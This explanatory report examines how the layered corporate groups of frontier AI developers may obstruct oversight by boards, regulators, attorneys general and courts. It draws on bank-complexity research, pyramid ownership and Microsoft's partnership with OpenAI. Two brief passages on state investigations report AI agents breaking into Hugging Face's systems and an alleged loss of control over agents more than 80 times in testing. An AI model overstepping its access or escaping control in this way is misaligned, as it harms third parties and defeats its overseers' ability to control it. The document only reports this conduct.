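# Corporate structure complexity as an obstacle to external oversight of frontier AI developers

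## Companies, groups and the people who oversee them

A frontier AI developer trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known examples. Although such a developer is commonly called a company, it is usually a corporate group, meaning a parent and the legal entities it controls, which often operate as one business. One entity may employ the researchers, another may sign contracts with customers, and a third may own the data centers. Some developers have also put a charity or a trust above the other entities. Governments, courts and the public want to know who controls a developer, who pays if its models do harm, and whether it keeps its promises about safety. The layered structure may make those questions harder to answer from outside, though how much harder, and compared with what, is disputed.

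### The parts of a group

A legal entity is a corporation, company, partnership or trust that the law treats as a separate holder of rights, property and debts. Under the Delaware Code's *Specific powers* (2012), for instance, a corporation can own property and can sue or face a lawsuit in its own name. (Delaware law comes up often in this subject because many American companies, Anthropic among them, incorporate in that state.)

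An invented developer, Larkspur, shows how the pieces fit. It has four entities:

| Entity | What it does | What it owns | Whom it mainly owes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larkspur Holdings | Owns all the shares of the other three and sets strategy | Those shares and the cash reserves | Its own stockholders |
| Larkspur Research | Trains and tests the models | The models | Its staff, and the agencies to which it must report |
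| Larkspur Access | Sells use of the models | Customer contracts and little else | Customers |
| Larkspur Compute | Runs the data centre | Land, buildings and chips | The lenders who paid for them |

Holdings is the parent and the other three are its subsidiaries. Two entities are affiliates if one controls the other or if the same entity controls both, so any two of the four are affiliates. Research and Compute, for example, are affiliates even though neither owns shares in the other.

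Suppose a hospital pays Access to use a Larkspur model. Access pays Research a licence fee, Research pays Compute for machine time, and Compute repays its lenders. To the hospital this is one business, but in law Access, Research and Compute are separate persons, linked by contracts, that answer to the same owner.

The separation matters most when something goes wrong. Under limited liability, owners, including parent companies, normally lose no more than they invested. If the model injures patients and a court orders Access to pay $400 million, but Access has only $50 million, the claimants can normally collect only that $50 million, because the data centre belongs to Compute and the reserves belong to Holdings. The claimants can try to show that Research or Holdings did something wrong itself, or ask the court to disregard the legal separation between Access and its owner and make the owner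 pay, which lawyers call veil piercing. The US Supreme Court kept both routes narrow in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about a pollution statute. According to Mondaq's *Environmental Law Bulletin*, the ruling means that a parent is liable for its subsidiary's acts only if a court can pierce the veil, and is directly liable only if it ran the polluting facility, not just the subsidiary.

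Chatman (2021) observes in *Corporate Family Matters* that corporate groups, such as Google, Apple and McDonald's, dominate the American economy. Chatman criticizes the law for treating each entity in a group as a separate person, which creates a "legal silo" that keeps information and duties inside that entity. As a result, Chatman argues, a group can appear to disclose everything while outsiders still don't see the group as a whole.

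### Boards and public benefit corporations

Each Larkspur corporation has its own board of directors. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board manages the corporation's business or directs its management, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can generally remove directors with or without cause. Holdings can therefore replace Research's entire board at any time, or fill it with its own executives.

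Directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders. The duty of loyalty requires them to avoid self-dealing and, according to *The Delaware Way*, a plain-language guide from the State of Delaware, to make a good-faith effort to see that the corporation has policies for obeying the law and that senior managers follow them. Courts seldom second-guess directors' decisions. Under the business judgment rule, even a decision that turned out badly stands if most of the directors had no conflict of interest and they acted carefully and in good faith. Delaware also protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers and employees tell them. This matters a good deal for safety because the directors of Research will usually learn of an alarming test result only if someone on the staff tells them.

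Several AI developers are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit corporations whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the corporation's conduct, and a public benefit named in its founding document. The public cannot enforce this requirement. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit, and only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balance. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough when that is less than 2%. The corporation must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted the benefit, but it does not have to publish the report.

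The PBC form weakens further inside a corporate group. If Larkspur Research were a PBC, Holdings would be its only stockholder, so the report would go to Holdings and, under the wording of the statute, only Holdings could sue.

Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, first ruled on the duties of public benefit corporation (PBC) directors in July 2026. A PBC that needed money had agreed to a financing that would raise its investors' stake from about 25% of the stock to nearly 85%, and other stockholders sued the directors who negotiated it. The court dismissed the claims, as Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026) report in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. Directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. The court held that PBC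 directors must instead balance stockholders' financial interests with the company's public benefit and the interests of people it affects. The statute protects them if they are informed and disinterested and a sensible person could approve their decision. A PBC board therefore has real freedom to put safety ahead of price, but outsiders have very little power to make it do so.

### What developers promise about safety

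A safety commitment is a developer's public or legal promise about how it will assess and limit the risks of its models. Many developers make these promises in a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities they will test for, the safeguards they will apply and who inside the company decides. The framework of G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, uses fairly typical language. It creates a governance board to review safety protocols and investigate incidents, and it promises an annual transparency report and an annual external review. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 comparison of such documents, scores G42 at 75% for disclosing its governance to outsiders. However, all four members of the governance board are company officers, and the executive leadership must approve any change to the framework.

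California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it, to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A developer can therefore break the law by breaking a promise that was once voluntary. The incident reports and summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so the public does not see them.

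Developers also make promises to particular officials, usually in exchange for something. In October 2025 OpenAI needed California and Delaware to accept a restructuring. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California obtained commitments that charitable assets would serve their intended purpose, that OpenAI would prioritise safety, and that it would stay in the state. *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company, describes a more specific term of the agreement, which gave OpenAI's nonprofit parent a year to add a director with no seat on the company's board. The nonprofit did so in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Anyone can check whether a director has been added, but checking whether OpenAI prioritised safety requires evidence from inside the company.

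### Who does the checking

Verification means an outsider checks whether a developer is keeping a commitment, using evidence the developer does not fully control. Some possible checkers are much closer to the developer than others.

Boards are the overseers closest to the company. They are part of it but outside day-to-day management, and they see what management shows them. Trustees can be one step further removed. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, describes a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its directors.

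An auditor examines a company's records and reports on them to someone else. Financial auditors do this for accounts, and a safety auditor would do it for a developer's safety framework, for example by checking whether the developer ran the tests it said it would run before a release. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement in response to opposition, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis.

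Each regulator enforces a particular body of law and can ask for the information that law entitles it to. Some check less than people assume. The US Securities and Exchange Commission requires companies that sell shares to the public to describe their structure and risks, but the cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard warning that the commission has not ruled on whether the document is accurate.

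A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer and can demand documents, sue companies that mislead the public, and hold nonprofits to their stated missions. California's can also sue under SB 53 for up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 attorneys general was investigating OpenAI's handling of user safety, data and child protection, as Stan (2026) reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*. In July, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. Delaware's Department of Justice, which had approved OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier, then served the company with an investigative subpoena, according to Baker (2026) in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. California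 sued. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, argues that attorneys general no longer have the resources or the political will to hold large companies to account, and proposes that Congress charter AI developers instead.

In most of these accounts, courts get involved last. They decide only the cases that plaintiffs bring against the defendants they name, and a plaintiff with a grievance against Larkspur has four possible defendants to choose from.

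### The argument in four premises

The case for treating corporate structure as an obstacle to oversight runs as follows.

1. The structures of AI developers are complex, or are becoming so.
2. Complexity separates those who decide from those who own the assets and those who owe the duties.
3. Overseers work entity by entity and cannot join the pieces.
4. This hinders oversight enough to matter beside the other obstacles.

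The conclusion needs all four, and they are not equally secure.

Frontier AI developers' corporate structures seem complex at first sight. Anthropic calls its governance structure "novel", and its prospectus describes five classes of common stock. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, added a subsidiary that capped investors' profits, and is now a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit parent. But size alone is unlikely to set AI developers apart, since Live Nation, a concert and ticketing business, consists of 739 entities by Chatman's count.

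Larkspur illustrates the claim about separation. Executives at Holdings decide to release a model early, but Research has the duty to report incidents, Access faces the injured customers, and Compute holds the most valuable property. This separation can be mostly formal, however. One parent owns everything, so an investigator who knows that also knows where the decisions come from. The separation is more serious when control is out of proportion to ownership. According to Gadinis (2026), OpenAI's nonprofit parent controls the company with about 26% of its equity. Gadinis also cautions that legal form determines who has authority over safety but not how they will use it, which applies to every structure of this kind.

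The evidence is mixed on whether overseers can treat a group of companies as a whole. Chatman finds no general scheme in American corporate law that recognises the relationships within a group, and notes that one Live Nation subsidiary, the record label Roc Nation, discloses nothing about its internal structure because it is a Delaware limited liability company. Competition law offers a looser parallel. Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, counts eight deals between leading AI developers and large technology companies that authorities in four jurisdictions reviewed, and nearly all of them fell outside merger law. Those deals tied separate businesses together, however, so they are weak evidence about oversight within a single group. California's lawsuit, by contrast, names both OpenAI's nonprofit parent and its public benefit corporation and treats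 them as one "OpenAI" throughout. Lawmakers could go further under a proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), which would regulate the developer's activities as a whole, including how it guards its research secrets, rather than only the properties of each model.

The last premise is the hardest to establish, because the other obstacles are large. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. According to the complaint, the state's subpoenas produced public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has yet tested these allegations. If they are true, the obstacle was the company's refusal to hand over evidence, since the state already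 knew which entities to sue.

The profit motive is another possible explanation for weak oversight. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google, an ordinary for-profit corporation, with OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three resolve conflicts between mission and profit in favour of profit. If that is right, a simpler structure would change little. The claim that complex structures hinder oversight therefore needs support from cases in which an overseer had the powers and the will to act but still missed something, or could not reach someone, because of how the company was divided into separate entities.

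One rival view is that the corporate layers are ordinary business practice, which AI developers follow for the same reasons as other large companies. Another is that some of the layers were an attempt to strengthen oversight. Fan and Nguyen give this view some support by tracing the unusual structures at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to concerns about AI safety.

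## What makes a corporate structure complex

Whether AI developers have complex structures depends on what one counts. The usual measure is the number of legal entities, and by that measure Larkspur, with four, is simple. But a small group can be hard to follow and a large one easy, so it helps to keep several measures apart:

- the number of legal entities in the group
- the depth of ownership, meaning how many layers of companies lie between the parent and the lowest subsidiary
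- the number of jurisdictions, each with its own laws and courts, where the entities have their legal homes
- links that do not depend on ownership, such as contracts, shares with special voting rights, and officers who serve several entities at once
- the mismatch between the legal entities and the teams that do the work

A mismatch between a company's legal structure and how it is managed is the easiest kind of complexity to overlook. Suppose the engineers who build Larkspur's safety filters have employment contracts with Access but report to a manager at Research. This doesn't change the number of entities, which is still four, or the single layer below the parent. But if a regulator asks Research for everything its employees wrote about the filters, Research will truthfully hand over only the manager's emails, because the engineers are employed by Access.

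### Complexity, opacity and novelty

People often call a structure complex when they mean that it is opaque or novel. A structure is opaque if outsiders cannot see it, and novel if they can see it but have no precedent for dealing with it. Disclosure removes opacity, and a few court rulings may supply the missing precedent, but a complex structure can still be difficult to oversee after both.

Complexity, opacity and novelty can each occur without the others. JPMorgan Chase had 4,059 subsidiaries in June 2013, according to *The Corporate Complexity of Global Systemically Important Banks* (Carmassi and Herring, 2016). That structure is complex, but the Federal Reserve publishes a list of the subsidiaries with the chain of ownership, and American regulators have dealt with bank holding companies since the 1950s. Roc Nation, the record label, is opaque because its legal form keeps its internal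 structure private, but that structure may be simple. The public benefit corporation is a novel form that need not be complex or opaque. A single company can take that form, and anyone can read the statute, but until July 2026 directors had no Delaware ruling on their duties.

### What researchers have counted

Most research on group structure concerns banks, because the 2008 financial crisis left governments struggling to wind up groups whose structures they could not map. *Measures of Global Bank Complexity* (Cetorelli and Goldberg, 2014) examined 170 banking groups as of the end of 2012, of which 135 were foreign groups with branches in the United States and 35 were American groups with operations abroad. For the foreign groups, it counted an entity only if every ownership stake in the chain above it was at least 50%.

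Most of the foreign groups had fewer than 100 entities, but fifteen had more than 500 and the largest had 2,729. Some ownership chains were ten layers deep. Only about a quarter of the more than 29,000 entities belonged directly to a group's top parent, so anyone who looked only one layer down would have missed most of them. United Bank for Africa had about two dozen subsidiaries, mostly banks, in a single layer, while Deutsche Bank had nearly a thousand in its first layer and many more below it.

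Cetorelli and Goldberg measured geographic spread separately, with an index from 0 to 1. They divided the world into 13 regions, squared the share of a group's entities in each region, and added up the squares. The index is 13/12 × (1 − that sum). A group with a thousand entities, all in Japan, scores 0, while a group with one entity in Japan and one in Britain scores 0.54. A similar index measures how evenly a group's entities are spread across types of business.

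These measures were only weakly related to each other. Among the foreign groups, the number of entities (on a logarithmic scale) had a correlation of 0.31 with geographic spread and 0.03 with variety of business. The size of a group's assets explained about half of the variation in the number of entities, but only 15% of the variation in geographic spread and less than 3% in variety of business. An outsider therefore can't infer much about a group's geographic spread or variety of business from its size or number of entities.

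Carmassi and Herring studied 29 banks that regulators considered important to the stability of the whole financial system. The average number of majority-owned subsidiaries rose from 500 in 2002 to about 1,000 in 2013. In 2013 the number ranged from 56 at ICBC, a Chinese bank and one of the largest in the world, to 2,460 at BNP Paribas. Larger banks tended to have more subsidiaries, but this relationship was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for changes over time that affected all the banks. Large mergers still had a clear effect. By the Federal Reserve's count, JPMorgan Chase went from 1,569 subsidiaries to 3,406 in 2004, when it merged with Bank One, and had 5,384 after it absorbed Bear Stearns and the assets of Washington Mutual in 2008. Buyers often leave an acquired company's entities in place because closing them takes money and management time.

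A raw count of subsidiaries can also exaggerate a company's complexity. Most of these subsidiaries held almost no assets. Citigroup had 1,945 in June 2014, and only 31 of them had reported assets above $10 billion.

Counts of a bank's entities are also unreliable. At the end of 2013, Goldman Sachs had 356 majority-owned subsidiaries according to Bankscope, a commercial database, and 14,814 entities according to the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve sets a lower threshold for control, about 25%, and also counts other entities of interest to it, probably including companies in which Goldman had invested. Bankscope counts by ownership, so it misses entities that a bank controls in practice without owning them. Carmassi and Herring describe one such entity, a Cayman Islands company into which a bank moved billions of dollars of troubled mortgage securities. Outsiders held the shares, but the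 bank guaranteed them against loss and lent the company the other 96.5% of its funds.

### Lehman Brothers

The investment bank Lehman Brothers, which collapsed in September 2008, is the standard example of the damage a complex structure can do. Counts of its entities vary widely. Fleming and Sarkar's *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers* gives 209 registered subsidiaries in 21 countries, an internal Lehman Brothers document gives more than 1,200 consolidated subsidiaries, and IFR's *How Lehman was carved up, and hedge funds won big* gives more than 7,000 legal entities in 40 countries. Different definitions probably account for much of the gap. For example, the lowest of the internal document's three tiers is for entities with less than $50 million in assets, which some counts may leave out.

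Lehman's bankruptcy split the group along legal lines. The holding company filed under Chapter 11, the American procedure for reorganising or liquidating a company under court supervision. Its American brokerage entered a special procedure for brokers, its European operation entered administration in London, and its banks and insurers came under still other laws. There were at least 75 separate proceedings, according to IFR. Carmassi and Herring write that Lehman's legal structure bore little relation to how managers ran the business. They argue that once the entities were in separate proceedings, information became so fragmented that it was virtually impossible to preserve the group's value as a working business.

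Lehman's corporate structure explains only part of the difficulty of its bankruptcy. Fleming and Sarkar trace much of the difficulty to Lehman's more than 900,000 derivatives contracts (financial contracts whose value depends on the price of something else). Two years after the collapse, fewer than half of the claims on them had reached a final settlement. Lehman had also barely planned for bankruptcy. It engaged bankruptcy lawyers five days before filing, and the abruptness reportedly cost creditors as much as $75 billion. In 2011 GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported that some experts contrasted Lehman with CIT, a lender that agreed terms with its creditors before filing and had what they considered an orderly bankruptcy. CIT was a different kind of business, so the comparison can't show how much planning alone would have saved at Lehman, but it weakens the claim that the number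 of entities decided the outcome.

The Lehman case also concerns winding up a group, whereas overseers of AI developers mostly want to know about groups that are still operating. *The Janus Face of Bank Geographic Complexity* (Aldasoro, Hardy and Jager, 2020) comes closer, with data on 96 global banking groups from 2008 to 2016. Groups with more complex geography coped better with economic shocks in a single country, but prudential regulation, the rules meant to keep banks sound, had less effect on them. The result is a correlation, but it suggests that the same structure can make a company more resilient to some shocks and harder to regulate.

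### Efficiency or concealment

Companies create entities for many ordinary reasons, including legal requirements. New Zealand requires foreign-owned banks to set up a local subsidiary with some protection from its parent, and American regulators have long made banks keep certain businesses in separate companies. On average, 28 of the world's most important banks had 2.6 times as many majority-owned subsidiaries as the 28 largest non-financial companies. Carmassi and Herring think regulation is the likely cause of the difference, since both groups face broadly similar taxes.

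Taxes also give companies reasons to add legal entities. Companies can usually deduct interest payments from their taxable profits but can't deduct dividends, which encourages them to create affiliates that borrow. A holding company in the right country can also reduce the tax on moving money between foreign subsidiaries.

Separate entities also help with financing and risk. A group can put a business in its own entity so that losses there don't spread, or so that losses elsewhere don't reach it. Lawyers and bankers call this ring-fencing. Lenders to Larkspur Compute can value the data centre and the rent it earns without worrying much about a hospital's lawsuit against Larkspur Access. The separation probably makes the loan cheaper, but it is also why the hospital can collect so little.

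Some entities have no good reason to exist. Creating a new one can be easier than finding an old one to reuse, and Carmassi and Herring suspect that "lackadaisical housekeeping" explains part of the growth. JPMorgan Chase cut its count by a quarter, or more than a thousand subsidiaries, between its 2008 acquisitions and June 2013, a period in which regulators began to require large banks to plan for their own failure. The bank kept operating, so it presumably had not needed all of its subsidiaries.

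The existence of an entity, even one in Bermuda, is weak evidence that a company is hiding something. Comparing what the company tells the public with what it tells an authority in private gives better evidence. Publicly traded American companies must attach a list of significant subsidiaries, known as Exhibit 21, to their annual reports. Broadly, they must name any subsidiary with more than 10% of the group's assets or income, and may omit smaller ones that together would stay within that limit. The list gives names and places of incorporation but no financial information.

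In *Strategic Subsidiary Disclosure*, Dyreng, Hoopes and colleagues (2020) compared these lists with confidential tax filings for 2006 to 2015, in which companies had to report their foreign subsidiaries to the Internal Revenue Service. Most companies complied with the rule, but companies were more likely to leave out a significant subsidiary if it was in a tax haven or if the company received a lot of press attention.

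A preliminary draft by Dyreng, Hoopes and colleagues (2018) counts each company's presence in each country in each year as one case. Companies wrongly omitted a significant subsidiary from their annual reports in 1.56% of cases in tax havens, against 0.31% elsewhere. Because an annual report can cover many countries, the share of reports with an omission can be higher. In an interview with Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, *Majority of Publicly Traded U.S. Multinational Firms Use Tax Havens*, Dyreng says that about 8% of annual filings made it look as if a company had no operations in tax havens when it did.

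In the draft, companies with more press coverage omitted more subsidiaries in tax havens, but not more elsewhere. This is the best evidence of concealment in this research, because if the omissions were careless, coverage should make no difference or make companies more careful. Companies with a Big Four auditor omitted fewer subsidiaries. These findings don't prove what any particular company intended, but carelessness is a poor explanation for the overall pattern.

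A company can also shorten its list without breaking the rule. In 2013 Gramlich and Whiteaker-Poe documented that the lists of Google and Oracle had shrunk dramatically from one year to the next. According to Dyreng and colleagues' summary of the study, nothing indicated that the companies had disposed of the missing subsidiaries. The 10% rule makes such cases difficult to judge from outside, because a company may have been listing minor subsidiaries voluntarily and then stopped. That would be lawful, but the public would lose information.

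Stricter disclosure rules are not enough without enforcement. British rules required companies to disclose the location of every subsidiary, but about half of the FTSE 100, the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, had left some out. *Public Pressure and Corporate Tax Behavior* (Dyreng, Hoopes and Wilde, 2014) studies what happened after ActionAid, an activist charity, publicly pressured these companies. The 2018 draft reports no known case of the US Securities and Exchange Commission fining a company for an incomplete Exhibit 21.

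The American companies were hiding these subsidiaries from the public, but the tax authority knew about them. The Securities and Exchange Commission could not check the lists against the tax records because the law keeps tax filings private even from other agencies. One overseer can therefore see a structure that another in the same government cannot. When overseers cannot piece together a corporate group, the obstacle is sometimes a confidentiality rule between agencies and has little to do with the company's structure.

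### Where five AI developers stand

No public source counts the entities of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as researchers have done for banks, so ranking them by number of entities or jurisdictions would be guesswork. The other measures allow a rough comparison.

| Developer | Known layers of ownership | Links other than ownership | Fit between entities and teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
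| OpenAI | A nonprofit parent above a public benefit corporation | The nonprofit controls the company with about 26% of the equity; the two boards overlap | Little public information |
| Anthropic | A public benefit corporation owned by its stockholders | A trust elects most of the directors; five classes of common stock | Little public information |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Google, which belongs to Alphabet | Founders' shares in Alphabet carry extra votes | Loose: Google formed it in 2023 from DeepMind, a London company, and an in-house team |
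| Meta | The listed parent develops the models | Mark Zuckerberg's shares carry extra votes | AI research is a division of a much larger business |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX since February 2026 | Elon Musk runs both SpaceX and Tesla | Unsettled after mergers with X, a social network, and then SpaceX |

OpenAI and Anthropic stand out because their structures are new and include links that do not depend on ownership. Public documents describe Anthropic's trust, for instance, but it is much less certain how courts would treat a dispute between the trust and the stockholders. Alphabet and Meta have more familiar arrangements, since many listed companies give their founders extra votes, but each is a huge group in which AI is one activity among many. xAI is the closest of the five to the banks that grew by merger. It also resembles what Chatman calls a corporate family, a term that covers companies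 with shared management as well as shared ownership. Musk's businesses are one of Chatman's main examples.

Little public information is available about each group's structure below the top. The lists of subsidiaries that Alphabet and Meta file with the Securities and Exchange Commission need not show which subsidiaries own others, which entity employs a given team, or which one holds the models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both filed to sell shares to the public and will be subject to the same rule once they are listed. American banks must report changes in their structure to the Federal Reserve, but AI developers have no equivalent duty.

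The 10% threshold is a particular problem for AI because it measures a subsidiary's importance by its assets and income. That makes sense for investors, but an AI laboratory could train some of the world's most capable models and still account for less than a tenth of the assets and income of a group as large as Alphabet. The group could then lawfully leave the laboratory's legal entity off its list of subsidiaries.

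## Who holds control in a layered group

Even with a complete list of a group's subsidiaries, an outsider could not tell who decides what they do. That power to decide is called control, and it differs from a cash-flow right, which is economists' term for a right to a share of the profits. The two normally go together because an ordinary share carries one vote and an equal portion of any dividend. But companies can separate them, as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have.

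### Forms of control

Votes are the most familiar source of control. Anyone with more than half the votes can normally elect the board, but counting shares is not enough to identify that person, because some shares carry more votes than others. SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns xAI, has Class A shares with one vote each and Class B shares with ten, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a preliminary prospectus.

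A party can have the power to appoint directors without holding a majority of the votes. A company's charter may give the right to fill some board seats to one investor, the holders of one class of shares or, as at Anthropic, a trust. Whoever appoints most of the directors usually controls the board's decisions.

A veto gives its holder less control than the power to direct a company. Suppose the lenders to Larkspur Compute must approve any new debt. They can stop the company from borrowing for a second data centre, but they can't make it build one. Most of Microsoft's formal rights over OpenAI were of this protective kind, according to *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by the Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's merger regulator.

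Contracts can also assign control directly. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI's for-profit business was managed by OpenAI GP LLC, which the nonprofit parent wholly owned. Microsoft, the largest investor, had put in more than $13 billion by early 2025 but could not appoint any directors.

Dependence is the hardest form of control to see from outside, because it need not appear in any governance document. A developer that can get enough computing power from only one supplier will hesitate to cross that supplier, even if the supplier has no shares or board seat. Anthropic has agreed to buy computing power from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), which makes it a very large customer of a company that owns a rival developer. Whether SpaceX gains any hold over Anthropic depends on how quickly Anthropic could replace that computing power,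 which is hard to judge from the price.

### Control without most of the profits

Layers of ownership can give someone control of a company but only a small part of its profits. Suppose an investor owns 51% of company A, A owns 51% of B, and B owns 51% of C. The investor can elect A's board, which can use A's shares to elect B's board, which can use B's shares to elect C's board. The investor therefore controls C but has a claim to only about 13% of its profits.

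Suppose C pays out $100 million and A and B pass on everything they receive. C's outside shareholders get $49 million, B's get about $25 million and A's get $12.7 million. The investor gets the remaining $13.3 million, or about 13% of the payout (0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51).

Economists call this arrangement a pyramid. If the controller holds a fraction s₁ of the first company, the first company holds s₂ of the second, and so on, the controller's share of the last company's profits is

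α = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

A shareholder controls every company in a chain as long as they own more than half of the first company and each company owns more than half of the next. *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity* (Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis, 2000) points out that a long enough chain can make the controller's share of the last company's profits as small as the controller likes. Real pyramids are often controlled with less than half at each step. In the 1990s, the family of the Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing held 35% of Cheung Kong, which held 44% of its main operating company, Hutchison Whampoa. That gave the family a claim on about 15% of Hutchison's profits.

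A controller can get the same result without layers by giving shares different numbers of votes, an arrangement called dual-class stock. The Swedish holding company Investor had about 95% of the votes in the appliance maker Electrolux with less than 7% of its equity.

Companies in a group can also own shares in each other. Thailand's Charoen Pokphand group directly owned only 2% of an agricultural company, CP Northeastern, but it also owned 33% of CP Feedmill, which owned 57% of CP Northeastern. Another of the group's companies owned a further 5% of CP Feedmill. These layers obscured the group's control, because an outsider who looked only at CP Northeastern's shareholders would have seen the group listed with a trivial stake. Bebchuk and colleagues repeat a common view that such holdings are popular in Asia because they obscure control.

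The gap between control and profits matters because it changes what the controller wants. Bebchuk and colleagues model a controller choosing between two projects, X and Y. The total value of a project, V, includes a private benefit, B, that only the controller receives, perhaps by steering business to another company the controller owns. The controller's own gain is therefore α(V − B) + B. If X brings the larger private benefit, the controller will choose X even though Y is worth more in total, provided that

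V(Y) − V(X) < ((1 − α) / α) × (B(X) − B(Y))

Suppose the extra private benefit is worth 3% of X's value. A controller who receives half the profits will pass up Y only if Y is worth less than 3% more than X. For the investor in the 51% pyramid, the threshold is nearly 20%, and for someone with a tenth of the profits, it is 27%. The potential waste grows at an increasing rate as the controller's share shrinks.

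This model covers losses to other shareholders but not harm to the public. In the model, a sole owner of an AI developer, with α equal to 1, would have no reason to worry about injured members of the public unless the company had to pay them. The gap between control and ownership can help explain why a controller might risk other investors' money on a hasty release, but not why a company would neglect public safety in general.

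There is reasonably good evidence that gaps between votes and ownership do damage, but it doesn't single out layers as the cause. Bebchuk and colleagues report that a 1999 survey of ownership around the world by La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer found that pyramids were widespread and were the most common way to control a company with a minority of its equity. Bennedsen and Nielsen (2004), in *Separating the Impact of Dual Class Shares, Pyramids and Cross-ownership*, examined more than 4,000 listed companies in 14 Western European countries. Companies in which votes and ownership diverged were worth less, especially where the law protected investors poorly. Dual-class shares went with a larger loss of value than pyramids did. If layers were the main problem, pyramids should have gone with the larger loss, since dual-class shares need only one company and anyone can read its charter.

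Pyramids may also exist for reasons that have little to do with votes. In *A Theory of Pyramidal Ownership and Family Business Groups*, Almeida and Wolfenzon argue that a family builds one to pay for new ventures. Starting a new company through one it already controls lets the family use all of the older company's retained profits, including other shareholders' part, which is attractive when outside money is expensive. The theory fits AI developers fairly well, because they need a great deal of capital and several have turned to richer affiliates for it.

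### Partnerships that fall short of control

Large technology companies have invested plenty of money and computing power in several AI developers but hold few votes in them. Competition authorities had to decide whether this amounted to control, which determined whether they could act at all. As Vaithyanathan explains, the first step in merger review is to establish whether a deal gives one company enough power over another's strategic decisions. If it doesn't, the deal generally goes ahead, however much influence the buyer has gained.

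British law recognises three levels of control, and the lowest, material influence, is easy to reach. A company has it if it can materially influence another company's policy, which covers strategic direction and market behaviour. It has de facto control if it can determine that policy, and de jure control if it holds a controlling interest, such as most of the votes. Moving up a level can count as a new merger, as the law firm Macfarlanes notes in its account of the OpenAI case. The CMA looks at the substance of a relationship as well as its legal form, and accepts that no "bright line" separates material influence from de facto control.

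The CMA believed Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since its first investment of $1 billion in 2019, and Microsoft came to accept this during the investigation. But the CMA normally has only four months to refer a completed merger for an in-depth investigation, counted from the deal or from when the material facts come out. It had not investigated in 2019, when OpenAI was selling nothing in Britain. In February 2023 Microsoft sent it a note about a new $10 billion agreement, and the CMA again declined to investigate because it thought Microsoft's level of control had not changed. By the end of that year, the CMA could examine only whether Microsoft's influence had since grown into de facto control. A technology company that buys influence over a developer that is still small may therefore never face a review of that influence.

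The events that prompted the investigation began on 17 November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive. Microsoft, the largest investor, learned of the decision less than an hour before the public did. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman, then offered a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted one. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. On 21 November OpenAI announced Altman's return and a largely new board.

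The CMA read internal documents from both companies and found that Microsoft had less influence over these events than an outsider might assume. Microsoft had no part in the dismissal. Altman might not have returned without its help, but OpenAI's executives and staff had also put heavy pressure on the board. Altman consulted Microsoft about the new directors, but its view did not decide the matter. The episode is a warning against judging control by formal powers alone, because the directors had a clear legal right to dismiss the chief executive but had to give way within a week to people with no votes on the board.

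Supplying computing power gave Microsoft stronger leverage. The CMA found that Microsoft could exert significant pressure on OpenAI because it had been OpenAI's exclusive supplier for years while OpenAI's needs grew rapidly. In January 2025, while the investigation was still open, the companies loosened the arrangement. Microsoft kept only a right of first refusal on most new capacity, meaning it could choose to supply that capacity before OpenAI went elsewhere, and OpenAI could build more data centres with other partners. Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property, though OpenAI kept some rights for itself and the agreement excluded some technology.

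The authority concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but could not set its commercial policy. OpenAI had found new investors, reduced its reliance on Microsoft's machines and made deals with other companies, sometimes against Microsoft's interests. Because Microsoft's level of control had not changed, the authority had no merger to review.

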